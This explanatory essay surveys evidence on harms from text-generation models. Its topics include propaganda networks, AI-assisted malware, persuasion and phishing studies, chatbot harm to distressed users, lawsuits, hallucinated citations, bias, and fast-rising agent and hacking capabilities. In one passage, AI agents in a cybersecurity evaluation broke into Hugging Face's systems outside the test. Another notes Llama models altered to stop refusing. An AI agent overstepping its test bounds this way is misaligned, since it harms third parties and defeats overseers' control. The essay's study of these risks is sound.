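A Russia-linked network called CopyCop works similarly. Over three days in May 2024 it registered 120 websites aimed at the American election, and more than 1,000 invented authors appeared on its pages. In *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), the security company Recorded Future found that social media users had hardly shared the network's new AI-generated articles by early June. Josh Goldstein, who has studied AI-written propaganda, made the general point to Hanks, the editor of the news site The Debrief, that a propagandist's use of AI is no reason to think the propaganda works.

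By September 2025, CopyCop was running models on its own computers. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* identifies two that it was probably using, both versions of Meta's Llama 3 altered so that they no longer refused requests. Each has 8 billion parameters, about five times as many as GPT-2 but still small for 2025. Musser's model predicts this choice, since a network that runs its own model has no provider to ban it, and a small model is good enough for rewriting news. However, Recorded Future saw only marginal improvements in the network's reach, resilience and credibility.

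Open models have also turned up in malicious software. In July 2025 Ukraine's national computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported that government bodies had received emails that appeared to come from a ministry and carried a program it named LAMEHUG. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) says the program collects information and documents from a victim's computer, using a language model to turn plain descriptions of these tasks into commands. CERT-UA attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, the program used a 32-billion-parameter coding model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released openly. It reached the model through an online service, so a provider could at least have cut off access.

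Spies were stealing documents by email long before language models existed, and CERT-UA does not say that the model helped LAMEHUG steal more. Still, the case suggests that serious attackers are not interested only in the most advanced models. APT28 is the sort of well-funded group that OpenAI could not observe in 2019, and it apparently made do with a mid-sized model that was free to download.

These cases complicate the argument's first step. Releasing one more small model adds little, because CopyCop could use a different one. But every developer can say the same of its own model, and their combined harm could be considerable even if the harm from each is close to zero.

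### Can a model out-argue a professional?

Unlike a propaganda article, a chatbot can answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people who were good at persuasion and had strong reasons to try. The four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The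 debaters chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could study their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
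| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups, persuasion followed the number of claims more closely than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. This would help a propagandist, since a model can produce false claims as quickly as true ones.

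The fourth experiment used real money. Participants spoke to Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, or to a fundraiser from a company that had spent seven years collecting for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more. The result is relevant to fraud because fraudsters also try to persuade strangers to hand over money, but giving part of a research bonus to a famous charity is very different from wiring savings to a stranger.

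The effects faded. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision to donate. A 1.9-point shift that lasts for months after a single chat is still notable. But Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to talk to the AI, and someone who wanted to move opinion would also have to get people to talk to it, probably more than once.

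The experiments also tested leading commercial models, so they do not show how a small open model would do. Because sheer volume is important, such a model might do better than its general ability implies, but this is an untested guess.

### Why didn't AI transform the 2024 elections?

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered the results of elections in 2023 and 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in those years, and many commentators had expected AI to wreck the elections. AI was used in some incidents, such as calls to up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters in a synthetic version of President Biden's voice, but those relied on generated speech, not text.

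Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, argue that anyone familiar with research on campaigns should have expected this. A flood of false articles can change an election only if people see the articles and are persuaded by them. People's attention is limited, and a model cannot increase it. The internet already held far more low-quality material than anyone read, and the people who consume most of it seek it out because it fits what they already believe. A crude lie serves them as well as a polished one, so better text adds little. Writing a personalised advertisement may cost almost nothing now, but showing it to the right voter costs as much as before.

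Persuading voters is also hard with any tool. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments which estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. In another study, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites an estimate that the Russian campaign of 2016 reached 126 million people on Facebook, but researchers still disagree about what it achieved.

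Part of this case is out of date. Simon and Altay wrote that models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues have since found them much more persuasive than skilled people in conversation. Campaigns in 2024 mostly used AI for routine tasks such as drafting emails, partly because staff did not know how to do more with it, and that kind of obstacle tends to shrink. Voters' habits are also changing. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) noted that millions of people were using chatbots both to look up election information and to create it. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already giving it the attention that a propagandist has to work to get.

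The rest of the argument holds up better. The rapid decline in Hackenburg's results and the lack of interest in CopyCop's articles both support it. But it concerns national elections in democracies, where voters hear from many sources. Simon and Altay accept that AI text could matter more where little other information is available, which might include local elections. The argument is also much weaker for fraud, because a success rate of one in a thousand would probably make propaganda a waste of money but may still earn a thief a good profit.

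### Phishing emails

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a trial that measured how many of 101 participants clicked a link in an email. The rate was 12% for control emails, 54% for phishing emails from human experts, 54% for those an AI system researched and wrote on its own, and 56% for those the AI produced with some human help. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people, and the margin of error on the higher figures would be roughly 20 points either way. The trial therefore shows that automated phishing emails can work very well, but not that they work exactly as well as an expert's.

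*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reported less dramatic results from a larger test inside a real organisation. It examined emails that appear to come from within the recipient's organisation, and tracked who entered login details. The test included several types of email, two of which were labelled "timely" and "common".

| Email | Recipients | Clicked | Entered login details |
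|---|---|---|---|
| Timely, by a person | 225 | 22 (9.8%) | 12 (5.3%) |
| Timely, by a model | 227 | 40 (17.6%) | 15 (6.6%) |
| Common, by a person | 228 | 2 (0.9%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| Common, by a model | 216 | 1 (0.5%) | 0 |

The model's timely email attracted nearly twice as many clicks as the human one, but only three more people gave away their details, which could easily be chance. The subject of the email mattered far more than who wrote it. On this evidence, an attacker gains more from not having to write the emails than from better prose. An expert can tailor only so many messages in a day, and a program that does equally well removes that limit.

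More recent studies add little evidence about how often a click on a phishing email leads to a loss. Because sending real attacks to unsuspecting people raises ethical problems, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measures how suspicious an email looks to volunteers. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asks people what they would do if they received one, and warns that their answers may not match how they treat emails in their own inbox.

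### What the AI companies catch

Companies that run models for the public can see some misuse directly. OpenAI's nine-month search for misuse of GPT-2 found almost nothing. But in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. These cases show that people now use these tools to do harm.

It shows much less about how much harm they do. The accompanying report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes people adding AI to methods they already had. For example, a scam network that appeared to operate from Cambodia tried to use ChatGPT to work faster and make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's next report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers romance scams and covert influence operations, and again finds that offenders combine AI with ordinary websites and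 social media accounts. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that OpenAI also saw no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. That judgement was about the models of 2025, and systems that can hack on their own are a separate problem.

It is fairly reassuring that text-generation models have not given propagandists new methods, because the old ones had modest effects. The lack of new methods is less reassuring for fraud, where the old ones already work. A scam network that answers twice as many messages a day can rob more people with the same methods.

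OpenAI is poorly placed to say whether this is happening. It can see a scammer draft a message, but the victim receives it on another company's app and sends the money through a bank. OpenAI also has an interest in appearing vigilant and in making its products seem safe, so outsiders have reason to treat its reassurances with some care. It can report only what passes through its own service. Several of the groups it caught also used other companies' models, and an operation like CopyCop, which runs a small model on its own machines, can generate text without any AI company seeing it.

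## What harm do text-generation models do when nobody intends it?

Propagandists and fraudsters use models to do harm, but a model can also harm users who intend none, such as a teenager who confides in a chatbot every night or a lawyer who asks one to find precedents. These cases matter because the first step of the argument is that a weak model is nearly harmless. The total harm from a model depends on how many people use it as well as on what it can do.

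As a rough formula, the harm in a week is

*N* × *p* × *s*,

where *N* is the number of users, *p* is the chance that a week of use harms someone who would otherwise have been fine, and *s* is how bad the harm is. Suppose *p* is one in a million. A model with 1,000 users would then harm one person in about 19 years, while a model with 1.2 billion users would harm 1,200 people a week.

Capability still matters, because people don't spend months confiding in a program that loses track of the subject within a page, as GPT-2 tended to. The counterargument therefore applies mainly to GPT-2's successors, which are good enough to attract a billion users but still far weaker than the systems Shlegeris feared.

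### What researchers predicted in 2021

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made the best-known case for taking unintended harms seriously in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company in a dispute over the paper.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with the training text. Developers take it from the web, where some groups write far more than others. GPT-2's text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Nobody can check that much text, so a model learns the prejudices in it along with the grammar. The paper calls the model a parrot because it learns which words tend to follow which, without reference to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because people understand language by assuming that somebody meant something by it. A mistake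 or a slur therefore looks like a considered statement. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

Researchers still dispute whether language models understand anything, but the argument about harm doesn't depend on the answer, because a model that partly understands can also mislead a trusting reader. To illustrate the environmental cost, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited an estimate that one unusually elaborate training exercise had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. However, Google researchers later calculated that this estimate was 88 times too high.

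Later in 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, sorted 21 risks into six areas in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. The areas are discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from talking to something that seems human, and damage to jobs and the environment. The four misuses OpenAI listed in 2019 all fall under malicious use. Harms in the other five areas can occur without anyone intending them.

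### How many users are in distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The last column applies the same rates to a later count of 1.2 billion users.

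| Sign in the week's conversations | Share of users | Of 800 million | Of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The 1.8 million figure counts people in distress, so although critics of the "small harm" view can fairly cite it, it doesn't measure how many people the model harmed. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, and some may have felt better after the conversation. A far higher share of callers to a crisis line are suicidal, and people don't take that as evidence that the line harms them.

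The number is also less exact than it looks. It is the product of a rate from October 2025 and a later user count, by which time both the model and its users had changed. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, that its system had to accept some false alarms to catch real cases, and that one person could appear in more than one category, so the rows should not be added together.

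To tell whether a chatbot harms distressed users, we would need to know how the same people would have fared without it. World Health Organization figures imply that about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 108,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would die by suicide each year, or 2,000 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them would leave disturbing conversations behind. If the chatbot raised or lowered the risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 1,000 deaths a year, but reading the conversations could not show which was happening.

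The usual way to test whether a chatbot causes harm is to give it to one randomly chosen group, withhold it from another and compare the two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in suicides, researchers would need to follow about 18 million people in each group for a year. It would be more practical for a company to release a safer model to some randomly chosen users before others and compare how many in each group later need emergency care.

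How much harm a chatbot does also depends on what it is compared with. Someone deciding whether chatbots should exist would compare ChatGPT with no chatbot, whereas someone judging OpenAI's conduct would compare ChatGPT with a safer version the company could have built. OpenAI's tests provide some evidence for the second comparison. In difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 27% of the time, and an updated version did so 92% of the time. For suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose hard cases and set the standard itself, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. But they suggest that much of the bad behaviour was avoidable, since the company greatly reduced it within about ten weeks.

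### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Researchers can run trials on loneliness because it is much more common than suicide. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, which included OpenAI staff, randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. People who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start.

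Heavy use may not have caused this harm, because the participants chose how long to talk. Someone having a bad month might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. No group went without a chatbot, so the slight average fall in loneliness over the four weeks could also have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games as a comparison, for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. With about 90 people per group, a simple comparison at the end would detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations about three times in four, but an effect of 0.2 only about one time in four. The trial therefore makes a large average effect unlikely but cannot rule out a small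 one. People who attributed more human qualities to Replika also reported that it affected their relationships more, which fits Weidinger's worry about systems that seem human.

In a larger experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted numbers inside an open model to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder. They had 2,028 British adults talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 have a single conversation. At first people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Users of the warm versions also felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this gap widened over the month. The month of use had no discernible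 benefit for their psychological or social health.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people coming to want something they enjoy less and less. It is the best experimental evidence for emotional dependence, though six points of sadness is far less serious than a ruined life.

None of these trials could show much about the worst cases. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a group of 981 users would include only one or two people showing signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The average outcome can also stay the same when a chatbot helps many people a little and badly hurts a few.

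There is also evidence that chatbots help people. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth, 210 adults with mental health problems either used it for four weeks or waited. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among depressed users, significantly more than among those who waited. But specialists designed Therabot and staff monitored its messages, so the result may not apply to a general chatbot. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Most of those interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, also thought the relationship had done them good, and some used it for support between therapy sessions. One preferred AI to people because it "is always positive", which could be dangerous for somebody whose beliefs need challenging.

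### The lawsuits

Courts have to decide individual cases, which research trials cannot do. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in early 2024 after becoming deeply attached to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother sued that October. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others in January 2026. The terms were not immediately available. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its bots. By October 2026 the company was bankrupt (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

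The main case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His parents say that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and encouragement. OpenAI denies causing his death and blames his "misuse" of the product (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). It also says that he began having suicidal thoughts at 11, years before he used ChatGPT, and that people close to him ignored his cries for help. Even if that is true, it would not rule out harm from the chatbot, because a bad reply is most dangerous to someone already at risk.

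In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve such cases against OpenAI. By December there were 33, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in The San Francisco Focal, a small local outlet. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, among the first eight cases.

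Other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused or reinforced delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, and both their estates say that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside hers, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but the ruling was procedural. Two people who sued in October say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

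A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to strict rules on defects, or a service, as the company argues. Setzer's case does not settle this, and lawyers disagree about what the judge decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says she treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says she left the question open.

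Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed in October, chiefly accusing the company of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Google faces a similar private suit over a 13-year-old girl, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused a death. The number of suits could overstate or understate the number of victims, because a suit is only an accusation and many families will never see the conversations or find a lawyer. But the chat records in these cases are more specific than any evidence of harm found for GPT-2, and one proven death would be worse than all of GPT-2's known misuse.

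### False statements in courts and medicine

Weidinger and colleagues warned that people might suffer material harm by relying on false medical or legal information. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Two years later a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce ruling because the trial judge had relied on cases that apparently did not exist. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases involving such inventions, though it can include only those that somebody noticed.

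*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) put more than 200 legal questions to research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which look up real documents before answering. The products gave a false answer, or cited a source that did not support the answer, between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 without such a tool did so 43% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a lawyer who trusts a tool because it is usually right will check it less.

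Lawyers have a reason to check their opponents' citations, but a patient at home has no opponent to check a chatbot's advice. In 2025 doctors described a 60-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT about cutting salt from his diet, replaced it with sodium bromide for three months, and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT designed a schedule for a woman with epilepsy to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Another alleges that its advice led a pastor to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in the lung (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

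In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues tested how well language models help people with ordinary medical questions. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, while a comparison group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. Participants using the models did so less than 35% of the time, and were no better than the comparison group at choosing where to seek help. They left out details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several, problems that testing the models alone would have missed. This supports Bender and colleagues' emphasis on the reader, although the failure here was often poor communication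 rather than too much trust.

### Bias in decisions about people

Bender and Weidinger predicted that models would reproduce prejudice from their training text. Hofmann and colleagues tested for a subtle form of it in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They gave five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, statements in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked for judgements about the speaker. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials, they convicted 69% of these speakers and 62% of speakers of standard American English. Training with human feedback had made the models more polite about Black people when race was explicitly mentioned but had not removed the prejudice about dialect.

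The prediction that models would pick up social bias has held up well, but one cannot infer from it whom a given model will disadvantage, because bias does not always run in the expected direction. In 2023, Anthropic researchers tested their Claude 2 model on 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Without any correction, it favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured people over 60. Careful instructions greatly reduced these differences.

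These experiments measure what a model does when asked, not how many people lost a job or a loan because of it. People making the same decisions are biased too, so using a model instead could add little harm or even reduce it. But a modest error can do more damage when many employers use the same model. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their suitable applicants, independently of one another. A suitable applicant who applies to all ten has about one chance in 1,000 of being rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same model and it always gives the same answer about an applicant, the chance is one in two. Real employers would fall somewhere between these extremes.

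### The cost of reading it all

Clark thought that filling the web with low-grade text had probably been the most disruptive use of these models. Each piece does almost no harm, but someone has to read it to find out that it is low-grade. Researchers took two detectors, set to flag only 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, and ran them on new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024. More than 5% looked machine-written.

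Junk security reports that appear to be AI-generated have taken up the time of the handful of people who maintain curl, a free program that billions of devices use to move data over the internet. From 2019 the project paid outsiders who reported security flaws. By July 2025, according to Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, about 20% of that year's reports looked like AI-generated junk. He said only about 5% of all that year's reports described a real flaw, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. Three or four people typically worked on each report, for between half an hour and three hours.

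If three people spend an hour each on a report, they needed about 20 hours to find one real flaw when 15% of reports were genuine, and they need 60 hours now that 5% are. Musser estimated that running a model for one draft costs about a cent. The sender therefore spends almost nothing for a chance at a reward, while volunteers lose their evenings to checking mistaken reports. Many senders may have believed they had found a real flaw. Bender and colleagues had warned that such text would enter conversations with nobody accountable for it.

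Stenberg stopped the payments at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive. He did not object to AI itself. A few months earlier, a researcher using AI tools to analyse curl's code had sent him a long list of possible faults, and the project fixed dozens of them.

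## Are text generators and the feared future systems separate things?

An AI tool that finds faults in curl for its maintainers could find the same faults for an attacker. Such tools run on successors of GPT-2, which could do neither job. Shlegeris compared GPT-2 with far more powerful systems as if they were two different machines, one existing and nearly harmless, the other dangerous and not yet built. But if small changes to the first eventually produce the second, the claim that releasing a text generator does little direct harm will be true of only some models in the series.

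### From predicting words to taking actions

OpenAI's staff had reason to see GPT-2 as an early member of a series. They had trained it in four sizes, and each larger size predicted text better than the one before. Developers measure this with the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. In 2020 OpenAI researchers plotted the loss of many models against their number of parameters, *N*, on a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the value by the same amount. The points lay close to a straight line, which means that

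loss ≈ *k* / *N*ᵅ,

where *k* and *α* are constants. The researchers put *α* at about 0.08, so a model with ten times the parameters had about a sixth less loss, provided that its training data and computing power grew too. Meyer, in *The Trillion Dollar Chart*, a blog post, argues that the straightness of these lines is why OpenAI trained GPT-3 and later GPT-4. The company had good grounds to expect a better model before it paid for one. GPT-3 came out in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

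People who judged GPT-2 by reading its output had no such evidence. The loss was still falling as the models grew, but readers in the Cornell study found the two largest versions about equally credible, which could suggest that size had stopped mattering. However, the curve predicts only the loss, so nobody could tell from it whether the next model would write working code or a usable scam message.

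A larger model trained only to predict text is still awkward to use. It may follow a question with several similar ones, because web pages often list such questions together. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good answers, then adjust it to favour the kinds of answers people rate highly. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way, slightly smaller than GPT-2, to those of the full GPT-3. Further training can therefore make a model far more useful without making it larger.

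Next came reinforcement learning on tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. This works best when a computer can check the result, as with code or mathematics. A model trained this way can find methods that nobody wrote down for it to copy.

Finally, developers gave models tools by putting them inside a program called a scaffold, which has access to things like a web browser or a computer's command line. The model still works by predicting the next word, but when it writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, often with another command. This loop is what people usually mean by an AI agent. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) combined the last two methods in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, where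 they gave gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, extra training that rewarded it for alternating between reasoning and web searches.

Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined what had improved between GPT-4 and o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) classified the causes of 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1 failed this way only twice. Recovering from mistakes matters a great deal in long tasks because one early error can otherwise spoil hours of work.

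At no point in this history did somebody set the text generator aside and start on a different machine.

### How far has the series moved?

METR measures progress with what it calls a time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. They fit the model's results to

*p* = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task, *t* is the time a person needs for it, *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *σ* is a curve that turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half. The horizon *h* is therefore the length of task, in human time, that the model completes half the time. It measures difficulty, and a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes.

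The table gives GPT-2's horizon from Kwa and colleagues and the others from an updated set of tasks that METR (2026) published in January.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
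| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

The horizon grew nearly 10,000-fold in under seven years. It doubled about every seven months over the whole period, and every 89 days from 2024. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

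These figures are less certain than they look. METR timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and a correction in March 2026 changed some of the values. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear goals that a program can score. Models do worse on messier tasks, but Kwa and colleagues found that their performance on these was improving at a similar rate.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's older tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. With *β* calculated from those two points, the formula gives about two minutes at 95% success, though METR does not trust its data at such high rates. A company that wants a model to run its payroll needs 95% success, while a hacker who can easily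 keep trying may accept 50% or less.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models on hacking. AISI said the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks" two years before it tested Mythos Preview, as quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In April 2026 Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises. It was also the first model to take over a simulated company network in a 32-step test, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. If attempts are independent, an attacker who succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts.

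But the simulated network had no staff defending it, and on a real one a first failed attempt might alert them. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* notes that the model could not reliably attack well-protected networks on its own. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version completed the same test in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved test in three of ten. With only ten attempts each time, the rise from three to six on the first test could be chance, so the second test is better evidence of progress.

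In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* says nobody yet knows whether their results reflect a new trend or a single jump.

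In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the best existing models were solidly below the company's "High" danger level for cybersecurity. In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at "Critical", the level above High. That July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had already caused harm outside the test by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident involved neither a fraudster nor a trusting user, so it resembles none of the direct harms that people discussed in 2019.

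### A year-old reassurance from the laboratory

Hacking suits a text generator because hackers can do all their work at a keyboard. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also help with work done by hand. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory between June and August 2025. The tasks followed the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no teaching in biology. All could search the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

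Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The comparison is imprecise because so few people finished. The 95% interval ranges from models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The results for the smaller steps are more informative. In growing cells, 69% of people succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures before they stopped. But the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences or materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

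Language models outperform experts on many written biology tests, so the trial is a warning against judging danger by test scores alone. Bean and colleagues had found a similar gap with medical questions.

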